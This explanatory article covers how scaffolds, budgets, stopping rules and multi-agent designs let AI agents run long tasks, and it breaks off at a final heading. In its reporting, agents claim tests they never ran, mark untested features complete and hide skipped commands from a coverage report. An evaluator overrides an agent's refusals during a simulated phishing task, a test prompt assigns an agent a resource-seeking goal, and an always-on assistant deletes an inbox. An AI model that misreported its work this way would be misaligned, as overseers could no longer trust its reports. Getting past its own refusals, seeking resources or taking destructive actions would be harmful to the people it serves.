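# Eliciting long autonomous work from AI agents with a single prompt and goal

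## What it means to elicit long work from an agent

An AI agent is a language model (software that produces text in response to text) running in a loop: it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. The action is usually a computer command, such as opening a file or starting a program. Because the loop can repeat hundreds of times, a person can type one instruction, leave, and return to a finished piece of work or a useless one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on usage records of the company's Claude models, reports that some systems of agents operated on their own for hours by early 2026. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first prompt until the agent stops. How much a run produces depends on the model, the software around it and the operator, who is the person or organisation that sets the goal, chooses the software and the budget,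 steers the run and selects the results.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to "write a program that counts how often each word occurs in a text file, and test it." The software around the model, called the scaffold or harness, first assembles the prompt, which is the full text that the model reads. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the prompt in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It contains general instructions written for the particular model and a list of tools with the format for calling each. The tools are a shell, which runs typed commands, a plan that the model can update, and a web search. Further messages state which folders the agent may write to, when it must ask permission, the user's saved preferences, and the current folder. The user's request comes at the end.

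The model can respond with a tool call or with a message to the user. A tool call is the agent's action. It is text in a fixed format that names a tool and what to do with it, for example the shell and the command that lists the files in a folder. The scaffold executes the command, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The next call might write the program to a file, and the one after that might run it on a sample text. If the output lists "The" and "the" as separate words, the model can use that output to fix the code in its next call. Codex sends the full prompt with each request, so the model can use information from earlier steps only if it is in the prompt or in a file the model can open.

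Bolin explains that a turn ends when the model writes a message to the user and makes no further tool call. This stopping rule is weak because the model may be asking a question or reporting tests it never ran. A stronger rule requires a verifier, meaning a test, proof checker, second model or person that decides whether the work is correct. The prompt also grows with every step, but the model's context window limits how much text it can take into account at once. Codex therefore replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a set length.

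### What "a single prompt" hides

Two operators can request a word-counting program in the same words and get different programs. The request supplies only the user's goal, and it leaves open whether "don't" is one word and how much testing is enough. Whoever built or configured the scaffold supplies the standing instructions and the tools. A standing instruction to run every new program before reporting on it would change the run even if the request stayed the same. Without a shell, the model could write the program but not test it.

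The sentence also leaves out the budget, which operators set in money, hours, attempts or tokens, the units of text (roughly a word or part of one) that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave leading models far larger token budgets than evaluators usually allow. Average scores on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, rose by 11.7 percentage points when the budget increased from one million to ten million tokens. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which holds expert questions from many fields, rose by 11.9 points when the budget increased from 64,000 to five million. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software engineering tasks, nearly doubling a budget of 16 million tokens added 0.3 points. The mathematics result is imprecise because it rests on 12 problems and has a margin of ±11 points.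 Still, the contrast shows that evaluators of software work already allowed generous budgets, while the usual limits on the other two tests stopped some models too early.

An agent's capacity for long work depends partly on its training. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, that a scaffold around a language model does not by itself make a competent agent. Much of the ability comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to correct results. This method suits coding, where errors surface quickly, but is poorly suited to legal work and long-range planning, which Reid and colleagues name among the areas where agents struggle most. An agent asked for a word counter therefore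 relies on a routine learned in training (write, run, read the error, repair) that the prompt doesn't spell out.

### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, by prompting, scaffolding, a larger budget or fine-tuning (a short round of further training). Write S(m, c) for the score of model m in set-up c, where the set-up covers all of these choices. The elicitation gap of that set-up is then

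$$G(m,c) = \max_{c'} S(m,c') - S(m,c),$$

the distance between the score obtained and the score that the best available set-up would give. Nobody can try every set-up, so evaluators only ever see the best score so far, and the true gap may be larger than the one they report. It can be large. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study that put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, under low elicitation and at 62.2% under high elicitation. Narrowing the gap takes labour. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its work on long tasks, according to the same paper.

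This is why a measured score is a lower bound on ability. If an agent delivers a word counter that passes a sound test, the model can write one in at least one set-up. If the agent fails, the fault may lie outside the model. Guidelines from METR (2024) sort failures by how easily an evaluator could remove them:

- Spurious failures have a simple and general remedy, as when a bug in the scaffold cuts off the task instructions. Evaluators should fix these and run the task again, or count the run as a success.
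- Real failures have no obvious remedy, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult concept. They count against the model once the evaluator has made an honest effort to remove them.
- Trade-offs have a remedy that may do damage on other tasks. An agent that checks every step can exhaust its budget, but one that skips the checks will make more mistakes.

METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not tested whether failures really cluster in this way.

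The lower bound also holds only if the model did not memorise the solution during training or guess it. Even a valid lower bound on ability does not guarantee what an operator will receive. McFadyen and colleagues let an agent submit up to 999 answers in one attempt and credited the attempt if any of them was correct. When they counted only the first or the last answer, in runs where the agent got no feedback, the success rate fell on most of the benchmarks. Counting only the last answer matches the situation of an operator who has no verifier and takes that answer on trust.

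### Ability and the inclination to keep working

An agent may stop while it could still make progress. METR's guidelines list several ways this happens: completing part of a task and suggesting that someone else do the rest, waiting for an approval that will never come, and switching to an easier version of the task with plenty of budget left. In the running example, the agent might write the code, explain how the user could test it, and end the run. That outcome is poor evidence about whether the model can test a program. As a simple remedy for agents that submit unchecked work, METR suggests having the scaffold report the remaining budget and remind the model to check its answer.

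In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) separated what an agent could do from what it was inclined to do by overriding its refusals. When an agent refused a step, a human overseer replaced "I cannot complete this task" with "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the model continue. In one run, an attempt at a simulated phishing attack, the overseer overrode ten refusals, about 6% of the agent's actions.

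Pushing an agent to continue can be risky. METR lists both abandoning an approach too early and pursuing a hopeless one for too long under trade-offs. But stopping early does waste ability. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that letting the agent submit again raised the share of questions solved by 9.3 percentage points even without feedback on whether its answer was right, and by 25.2 points with feedback. Some of the 9.3-point gain must come from extra guesses, since any correct answer counted.

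### Three lengths of time

"The agent worked for five hours" can refer to the time the agent ran, the time a human would need for the same task, or the time since a person last intervened. Suppose an agent spends four minutes writing a word counter, which would take a programmer forty minutes. After one minute it asks whether capital letters matter, and the user answers at once. When the agent finishes, the running time is four minutes, the human time is forty minutes, and the time since a person last intervened is three minutes.

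The most quoted figure in this field is METR's time horizon, the task length at which an agent has a stated chance of success, often 50%. Task length here means the time human experts take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against mistaking the horizon for the time an agent can act alone. It adds that the human times are probably too long, because the people who set them knew less about each task than a professional would in an ordinary job. In a list of the method's limitations, METR (2026) notes that successful agents are usually much faster than humans. The same list gives the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, as about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

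Anthropic instead measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops, whether because it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The gap between these turn lengths and a horizon of nearly five hours is not enough to establish this, because an agent may need only minutes to do five hours of human work. Anthropic also warns that the two figures are not directly comparable.

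Better evidence comes from the company's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, a session with three interventions can last all afternoon without a long unattended stretch. A short turn also doesn't necessarily mean that the agent got stuck. In a sample of half a million completed turns, which Claude itself classified, 35% of the stops the agent initiated were to offer the user a choice between approaches.

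### From 2023 to 2026

The basic design has changed little since 2023. Toran Richards released Auto-GPT, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4 as an autonomous agent, on 30 March 2023. Kinniment and colleagues at ARC Evals, now METR, tested four agents of the same general type. Each agent received a goal and a list of available actions, then worked step by step until it returned an answer or had clearly got stuck. The simplest agent's standing prompt also gave it an "ultimate goal" of gaining and keeping control of as many resources as possible, whatever task the tester typed below it. The agents succeeded in nine of 48 runs, and none of them completed eight of the 12 tasks. They could find a password in a file system, but none could set up a Bitcoin wallet. For one agent, more than half of the failures ended in a repetitive loop.

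Later in 2023, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, by Davidson, Denain and colleagues, estimated how much such agents could still improve. It expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much training compute the model would have needed to reach the same score without the improvement. Most of the tools, prompts, scaffolds, selection methods and fine-tuning data it surveyed gave a gain above 5, and some above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. One agent scaffold gave a gain above 10 on a programming test, though each use cost about 80 times as much. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. A gain on one test also may not carry over to other work, whereas the benefit of more training usually does.

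Since then, model developers have taken over much of what the early scaffolds attempted. Reid and colleagues say agents' abilities began rising rapidly in late 2024, and they credit both training for multi-step work and better scaffolds such as Claude Code and Codex. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 50% horizon on software tasks rose from about 5 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours with Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The interval around the second estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few tasks long enough to test the model properly.

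METR has since added much longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities that keep growing and are getting harder to measure. Progress is weaker where no program can check the result. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is also unclear how much of the overall progress comes from the models themselves. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, finds that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold, and lists separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's among the field's most consequential open problems.

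## How a scaffold turns one goal into a long run

The basic loop is enough for a word counter, but it tends to fail on jobs that last for hours. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of engineering work at Anthropic, lists three common failures. The agent may attempt everything at once and run out of context halfway, a later session may see partial progress and declare the whole project finished, or the agent may mark features as complete without testing them from end to end. Designers have responded by adding parts to the scaffold, each of which uses tokens or time and can cause its own failures.

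Together the parts make a loop like this:

```
spec = expand(goal)                     # features, limits, acceptance tests
while budget remains:
    if context is nearly full:
        save notes to files
        context = summary of the run    # compaction
               or notes, new session    # handoff
    step = model(context)
    if step is a tool call:
        result = execute(step)
        add step and result to context and to the log
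    else:                               # the model has stopped acting
        verdict, reason = verify(spec, work)
        if verdict is "met":         stop and report success
        if verdict is "impossible":  stop and report failure
        add reason to context           # not yet met: go round again
stop and report that the budget ran out
```

After a crash, the scaffold rebuilds the context from the log and enters the loop again.

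### Specification and plan

A one-sentence goal leaves the agent to decide how much to build, and it often builds too little. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026), an account of work at Anthropic, reports that an agent with only a short prompt began coding at once and built fewer features than one that started from a written specification. Many scaffolds therefore expand the goal first, adding acceptance tests that the finished work must pass. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* advises operators to name one objective, one stopping condition, anything the agent must leave alone, and the commands that prove progress. An operator who can't yet define success can ask Codex to interview them and draft the goal, according to OpenAI's *Prompting*.

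An agent is more likely to take shortcuts when its criteria are loose. AI Hero describes a looping agent told to write tests for every command in a program. After three iterations, it reported that it had covered all the "user-facing" commands. It had skipped the internal ones, which the developer also used, and marked them so that the coverage report would ignore them. The developer responded by listing exactly which files needed tests.

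A specification can also spread an error through the whole run. In *A Brief History of Ralph*, Dex (2026) describes using one agent loop to turn a half-page note into specifications and another to build a productivity tool from them. Dex did not read the specifications or the code. The tool was bad, and the specifications turned out to be far from what Dex wanted. Rajasekaran told the planning agent to keep to product features and high-level design because a wrong technical detail at the start would carry over into everything built on it.

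The plan then divides the specification into tasks small enough to finish before the context window fills. *The Ralph Playbook* uses two prompts. The planning prompt has the agent compare the specification with the existing code and write a prioritized list of tasks, without writing any code. The building prompt has it take a task from the list, implement it, run the tests and save the change. The plan goes stale as the code changes, and an agent that follows a stale plan will do unnecessary work. The operator must notice when the plan is stale and run the planning prompt again.

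### Acting without a person present

An unattended agent can stall on its first command. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before any tool call that the user's settings don't already allow, and if the user is away, the run waits. An automatic mode prevents the stall by approving these calls, but it also removes the person who might have caught a harmful command. Gizmodo's *Nevertheless, OpenAI Persists With New Always-On Agent* (2026) describes an always-on assistant that deleted someone's entire inbox overnight.

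Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes two partial substitutes for the absent user. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a second copy of the model checks whether each shell command is safe. Designers can also route actions that are hard to reverse through dedicated tools that wait for the user's confirmation, so the run still stalls, but only for those actions.

### Notes, compaction and handoff

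A new session starts with no memory of the last one, so a long run needs a record on disk, usually a short progress file, a task list and the project's version history. These notes save the next session from rediscovering everything, but they waste the agent's attention if they are poor. When Anthropic had its models play Pokémon with a folder for notes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 31 files after 14,000 steps, two of them near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was still in the second town. After the same number of steps, Claude Opus 4.6 had ten organised files, including a list of lessons from its own failures, and had won three gym badges. Even accurate notes can cause the premature finish described above, because a later session may read a long list of completed features and conclude that nothing remains.

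When the context window fills, a scaffold can use compaction, as Codex does, so that the same agent continues from a summary. The summary may omit a detail that the agent needs hours later. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls decisions about what to keep irreversible, and nobody can know in advance which tokens a later step will need. Compaction also did not stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from starting to wrap up its work as it neared its own estimate of its context limit, a behavior Anthropic's engineers call "context anxiety."

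A handoff avoids this by ending the session and starting a new one with the same files and a written summary. The new agent has an empty context window, so it has no reason to hurry. But it starts with only the information in the handoff document, and Rajasekaran notes that each handoff adds tokens, delay and complexity.

Some newer designs try to avoid the loss by keeping the full record outside the context window. In Anthropic's hosted service for agents, the scaffold can fetch any stretch of the session log, such as the few events just before a particular action. The model still has to detect that information is missing and look for it.

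### Checking the work

Agents are poor judges of their own output. Rajasekaran found that they confidently praised work that a human observer would call mediocre, especially in visual design, which has no pass/fail test. A scaffold can assign the judgement to a separate verifier. Automated tests are the simplest choice where they exist. Otherwise, designers use an evaluator agent, a second model with its own instructions and a fresh context.

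Separating the evaluator from the builder helps less if nobody tunes the evaluator. In early runs, Rajasekaran's evaluator found real defects, judged them minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed bugs in less obvious places. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times before the grading was reasonable. This tuning took skilled work that doesn't appear in the one-line prompt, but it was still easier than making the builder critical of its own work.

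The criteria a verifier uses to judge the work also shape it. When Rajasekaran's grading criteria for web pages included the phrase "the best designs are museum quality", the designs converged on a similar look. The criteria improved even the first version of each page, before the evaluator had given any feedback, because the builder had read them.

### Recovery after a crash

Anthropic's hosted service originally kept the loop, the working files and the session record in one container, an isolated environment on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost. To find out why a session had frozen, engineers had to open the container, which often held customer data. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company moved the record to a log outside both the scaffold and the container. When the scaffold crashes, a new copy reads the log and resumes from the last event. When the container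 fails, the model receives an error message, as it would from any failed tool, and can request a new container.

The same idea supports much slower work. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for delivery. The software records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a crash, the program restarts from the beginning, skips each step that already has a recorded result and uses those results to rebuild its state.

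Prakash warns that a durable run can still be incorrect. If a supplier raises the price after the agent has placed the order, the agent will resume from an accurately saved but outdated record. And if the process crashes after sending an order but before recording it, a retry may order the same parts twice.

### The rule for stopping

An agent can quit early if its run ends whenever the model stops calling tools. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic offered a command, /goal, that keeps the agent working until it meets a stated condition. OpenAI introduced its version in Codex on 30 April and made it generally available on 21 May, according to *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem* (2026). The goal text is both the opening prompt and the test of completion. *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (2026) attributes most of the mechanism to two stored prompts that the software inserts at the end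 of a turn, one for continuing and one for the budget limit. The loop ends when Codex decides it has reached the goal or when the tokens run out.

In Claude Code, a separate model makes that decision. According to Anthropic's documentation, after each turn the software sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, which returns a verdict (met, not yet met, or impossible) and a short reason. If the goal is not yet met, the reason becomes guidance for the next turn. The small model can't run commands or open files. A condition such as "all tests in this folder pass" works because the agent runs the tests and the output appears in the conversation. If the agent only said that the tests passed, the small model couldn't check the claim.

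The "impossible" verdict addresses a defect in earlier loops. A plugin that Anthropic released in December 2025 told the agent never to declare success falsely, even if it believed the task was impossible or it had been running too long. *Ralph-wiggum is Bad and Anthropic Should Fix It* objects that an agent given a careless request that it couldn't satisfy would have no way to leave the loop. Claude Code's /goal also returns control to the user if the agent goes several turns without using a tool. Operators can add their own limits, and Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) gives the example of raising a home page's performance score to 90 and stopping after five tries.

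A rule that keeps the agent going can waste money while the agent waits. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* reports that Codex's goal mode restarted the model 0.03 seconds after every turn, even when the agent was just waiting for an outside process. Each time, the model reread a context of hundreds of thousands of tokens. In the firm's archive of 3,808 sessions, the 52 that used goal mode consumed half of all input tokens. People probably choose goal mode for their biggest jobs, so not all of those tokens were wasted.

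Other features let an agent run with no set end point. Claude Code can rerun a prompt at fixed intervals, or run a scheduled routine every hour until someone turns it off. In August 2026 Wired found code for a "Persistent mode" in OpenAI's public repository for Codex. According to Gizmodo's account of the report, the mode would keep the agent working until the user puts it to sleep, and a "Proactivity" setting would have it create follow-up tasks for itself. OpenAI had not released the mode by 27 August. Its value would depend on how well the agent can guess what its user wants next, and the experience of people who leave agents looping overnight gives some reason to doubt that it can do this well.

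### The Ralph loop

The simplest design for a long run fits on one line. Geoffrey Huntley, a software developer, published it in July 2025 and named it after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons*. In outline it reads:

```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | agent; done
```

A loop sends the contents of a prompt file to a coding agent, waits for the agent to finish, and sends the same file again. Every pass starts a new session with an empty context window. The agent learns what earlier passes did from the files they left behind, so these files take the place of compaction and handoff. The prompt describes the desired end state ("make the code match these standards"), and each pass moves the project a little closer to it. In its basic form, the loop runs until a person interrupts it, but the operator can add a stopping condition.

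Dex thinks the whole point of the technique is giving small pieces of work to independent, fresh context windows, and that running forever is incidental. Dex complains that Anthropic's official plugin missed this, because when the agent tries to stop, the plugin sends it back to work within the same session.

One of Dex's runs shows how much the operator contributes. An engineer had complained about messy interface code. Dex spent half an hour drafting coding standards with Claude, then another half hour revising them with the engineer, who knew the field better. The loop then ran for six hours on a prompt whose only instruction was to make the code meet the standards. The agent wrote a plan, worked through it and reported that it had finished. Colleagues liked the result but never merged it, because other people had changed the same code in the meantime. Dex now schedules such loops to run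 once a night and make one small change.

The method suits porting code especially well, because the original program shows exactly what the new one must do. *RepoMirror* (2026) describes an experiment where agents in such loops ported six codebases overnight, with about 1,100 saved changes, for a total of roughly $800. Huntley used a loop to build a programming language called Cursed, first in C, then in Rust and finally in Zig. He also observed "overbaking", his term for when a loop runs too long and adds strange features nobody requested, such as post-quantum cryptography. A persistent agent that invents its own follow-up tasks could easily do the same.

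### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

In March 2026 Rajasekaran described a more elaborate scaffold, which grew out of a smaller experiment in web design. In that experiment, one agent generated a page and another opened it in a browser, then graded it for overall design, originality, craft and function. Runs of five to fifteen rounds took up to four hours. Scores generally rose, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one, which is a reason to keep every version.

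The scaffold for whole applications has three agents:

- The planner expands a prompt of one to four sentences into a product specification.
- The generator builds one feature at a time, in stages called sprints, and saves its work in version control.
- The evaluator uses the running application as a person would, clicking through it in a browser, and also inspects the database and the program's internal interfaces.

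Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal until the two agree. They communicate through files. One sprint's agreement contained 27 criteria. After the sprint, the evaluator grades product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below its threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives a detailed account of what went wrong.

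Rajasekaran gave the same one-sentence request to a single agent and to the full scaffold, both using Claude Opus 4.5. The request was for a program for making retro video games, with editors for levels and characters and a mode for playing the result. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9. Its program looked plausible, but the game didn't work because the characters appeared on the screen but didn't respond to the controls. The scaffold took six hours and cost $200. Its planner expanded the request into a plan for 16 features over ten sprints, including sound, animation and an AI assistant for designing levels. The resulting game was playable, although a character could overlap with the platform it had landed on, and one level contained a wall too high to jump.

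The comparison is a weak test of the scaffold. It covers one prompt, with one reported run in each set-up, and the person who designed the scaffold judged the results. The two runs were also building different products, because the planner had enlarged the request. More seriously, the scaffold run cost 22 times as much. A fairer comparison would give a single agent $200 to spend, either on a much longer run or on about twenty attempts from which a tester picks the best, but Rajasekaran doesn't report one. The comparison is still useful for showing that the agent working alone delivered a game whose central feature was broken, and that an evaluator that pressed the keys would have noticed.

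Rajasekaran later tried to simplify the scaffold drastically, couldn't reproduce the earlier quality, and switched to removing one part at a time. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the sprints proved unnecessary, so Rajasekaran dropped them and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. This version took about four hours and $124 to build music production software from a one-line request, and the generator worked coherently for over two hours without sprints. The evaluator still found serious gaps. Users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and after a round of repairs the record button switched on and off without recording anything. Because the model, the scaffold and the task all changed between the two projects, the lower cost can't be attributed to any one of them.

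### Teams of parallel agents

In the designs so far, the agents mostly take turns. Agents in a team work at the same time. Operators can give each agent a different bug or feature, or have several agents attempt the same job and keep the best result. *Loop engineering* gives an example of the second approach. An hourly routine collects bug reports and, for each fix, has agents explore three solutions in separate copies of the code while a judge tries to find fault with them. Dividing the job saves time and keeps other agents' clutter out of each context window. Competing attempts protect against one bad early decision but cost several times as much.

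Coordination then becomes a problem. Two agents may pick up the same task or edit the same file in incompatible ways, and OpenAI advises users not to let two sessions modify the same files. Changes can also pass their tests separately but fail once combined. A developer writing at felixhellstrom.pages.dev ran a group of agents overnight and woke up to 11 proposed code changes, but called the efficiency terrible. The developer's list of repairs for the next version addresses these problems: lock each task before assigning it, rerun the full tests after merging, and check for agents that are still working before restarting the system.

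Parallel work complicates the stopping rule too. If a helper agent is still running when the main agent ends its turn, Claude Code skips the evaluation and waits. After half an hour, it has the main agent check the unfinished tasks and fix or stop any that are stuck. Mistakes in the goal also become more expensive, because some of Claude Code's workflows can start hundreds of agents. Anthropic recommends trying a small part of the work first.

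### Will better models absorb the scaffold?

Anthropic's engineers have argued that scaffolds go out of date because every part is based on an assumption about what the model can't do alone. Their best example is the handoff they built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which hurried to finish near its context limit. The next model they tried, Opus 4.5, no longer did this, and the handoffs became "dead weight". Simple tools can also work well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set the record on SWE-bench Verified in late 2024, at 49%, with only a shell and a text editor. (The higher score cited earlier for a model of that name suggests that it may have been capable of more than it achieved with those two tools.) According to a talk summarised by AI Engineer, runs of Claude Code grew from about 20 minutes to days. But Claude Code itself changed over the same period, so it's unclear how much of the growth came from better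 models.

*Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful case for a minimal loop. In its system, JAZ, the model acts by writing code, which can start further copies of the agent and read the complete history of the run from a variable. When the context window fills, the agent passes the remaining work to a new copy with a summary, a list of next steps and a reference to the entire history. The new copy can search that history for details the summary left out. JAZ with a small model scored 70% on the part of a simulated student's semester that depends on remembering distant events, compared with 62% for a specialised memory system.

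JAZ is called "minimal", but its scaffold still includes a handoff and a stopping rule. It inserts a warning when the context is nearly full, supplies a template for the handoff, and sends the agent back to work if it stops before attempting every task. The experiment supports replacing specialised machinery with a few simpler, more general devices, but not removing the scaffold altogether.

On the other side, Chen and colleagues argue in their survey that the scaffold, rather than the model, often limits the length of task an agent can complete. Rajasekaran expects scaffolds to remain useful, but for harder tasks. An evaluator is a waste of money on work the model already does reliably, but worth its cost on work just beyond that. As models improve, that boundary moves and operators ask for more. The two camps agree about most individual parts of the scaffold, but they disagree about whether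 people will keep setting tasks at the edge of what models can do, as they have so far.

There is little evidence on either side. Most of it comes from people describing systems they designed, usually based on a few runs. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell the systems they describe. Successful runs are more likely to be written up in a blog post, too. Li and colleagues repeated their memory test three times for each method, which is more than the accounts of Ralph loops, overnight teams or the game maker report. None of those accounts gives a success rate for repeated attempts at the same task, so an operator can learn from them how a design works but not how often it succeeds.

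Some parts of the scaffold are needed however this dispute is resolved. Even a better model can't restart itself after its server fails, and it shouldn't be the only safeguard on its own access to passwords. *Long-running Agents* estimates that a developer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and one data file. It argues that most of what Google and Anthropic have turned into products makes that pattern recoverable, secure and observable at scale.

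## Theory: why long runs fail and what lets them succeed

An agent can get almost every step right and still fail most of its long runs. Suppose a task needs n steps, each step succeeds with probability p whatever happened before it, and a single wrong step ruins the result. The run then succeeds with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n.$$

An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes a 100-step run about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Raising the per-step success rate to 99.9% increases the completion rate to about 90% (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90).

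If the first agent has a verifier that catches nine errors in ten and repairs each before the next step begins, the share of steps that stay wrong falls from one in 100 to one in 1,000. The success rate per step becomes 1 − 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.999, and the run succeeds 90% of the time, the same as if the model made a tenth as many errors and had no verifier.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps H that an agent can complete with success rate s:

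$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For a 50% success rate, H is 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. This gain of 0.9 percentage points would barely show on a test of single steps, but it makes the possible run ten times as long.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because agents often recover from errors. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) examined 1,794 runs of coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and found that 71% of the successful runs had recovered from at least one error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) shows how much recovery could matter, using a model with illustrative rather than measured probabilities. In the model, a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or lost. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of contamination, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of being lost. About one run in ten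 survives 100 steps if the agent never recovers, compared with about six in ten if a contaminated run has a 25% chance of recovering at each step.

### A constant rate of failure

Steps are an awkward unit, since one step may list the files in a folder and the next may redesign a database. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used human working time instead. Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. If the hazard is λ per minute, the agent completes a task of length t with probability

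$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

The horizon at success rate q is the length at which S(t) equals q, so T_q = −ln(q)/λ. Dividing one horizon by another removes λ:

$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32.$$

An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours should therefore have an 80% horizon of about three hours and 13 minutes and a 99% horizon of under nine minutes. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the source of Ord's data, the 80% horizons were actually four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

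The proposal also explains why an agent that can do one day's work is less likely to complete two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both days.

This reasoning assumes that a task is a chain of parts that must all succeed, that the parts fail independently, and that equal amounts of human time carry equal risk. Ord claimed only a rough fit to METR's 170 tasks and had not tested it formally. Human experts looked like an exception. They succeeded on about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would predict less than 1% success at 12 hours, but they achieved over 20%. This may be because people are better than AI agents at correcting their earlier mistakes. The human results also combine people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

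### Errors that lead to more errors

In both models, earlier steps don't affect the risk at the next one. But an agent reads its own earlier output, including any mistakes, before each new action.

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model received a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. At every turn it received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models compared, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns.

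To find out why accuracy declined over long runs, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share was wrong. The largest models without built-in reasoning, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, so length alone could not explain the decline. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. It disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Those models didn't refer back to the earlier answers in their written reasoning.

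Reasoning protects a model less well when the mistake concerns the problem it is still trying to solve, as when an agent makes its fifth attempt at the same bug. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a failed solution and told them to check it before writing their own. On 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 81.7% and that of the small open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9% to 18.8%. GPT-5 did not get worse on another competition. Telling the open models outright that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect.

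*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that earlier errors can mislead models, including newer ones, even on problems they usually get right. Its spatial reasoning test included Claude Sonnet 4.6.

More realistic tasks provide similar evidence. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same model on the same task and found that failed runs used fewer of the tools that successful runs usually used. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that, in such runs, an unusual tool call raised the chance of the next call also being unusual by 22.7 percentage points. Since the model and the task were the same, task difficulty can't explain the pattern, though something else that varied between runs might.

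Recoveries may be linked too. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors that were of the same type as an earlier one, and from 47.5% of those of a different type. This gap may exist because some types of error are easier to fix. Runs with partial recovery completed their tasks about as often as runs with no recovery.

These results are a reason to use fresh sessions, as handoffs and Ralph loops do. Sinha and colleagues' model lasted longer when it was shown only its most recent turns. But its task was to keep a running total, which needs only the latest value, while most projects depend on older decisions. Adding reminders can also do harm. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that in every trial where the rules were repeated before each step, within 25 steps the model made errors in recognising records it had already seen.

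### An early wrong plan

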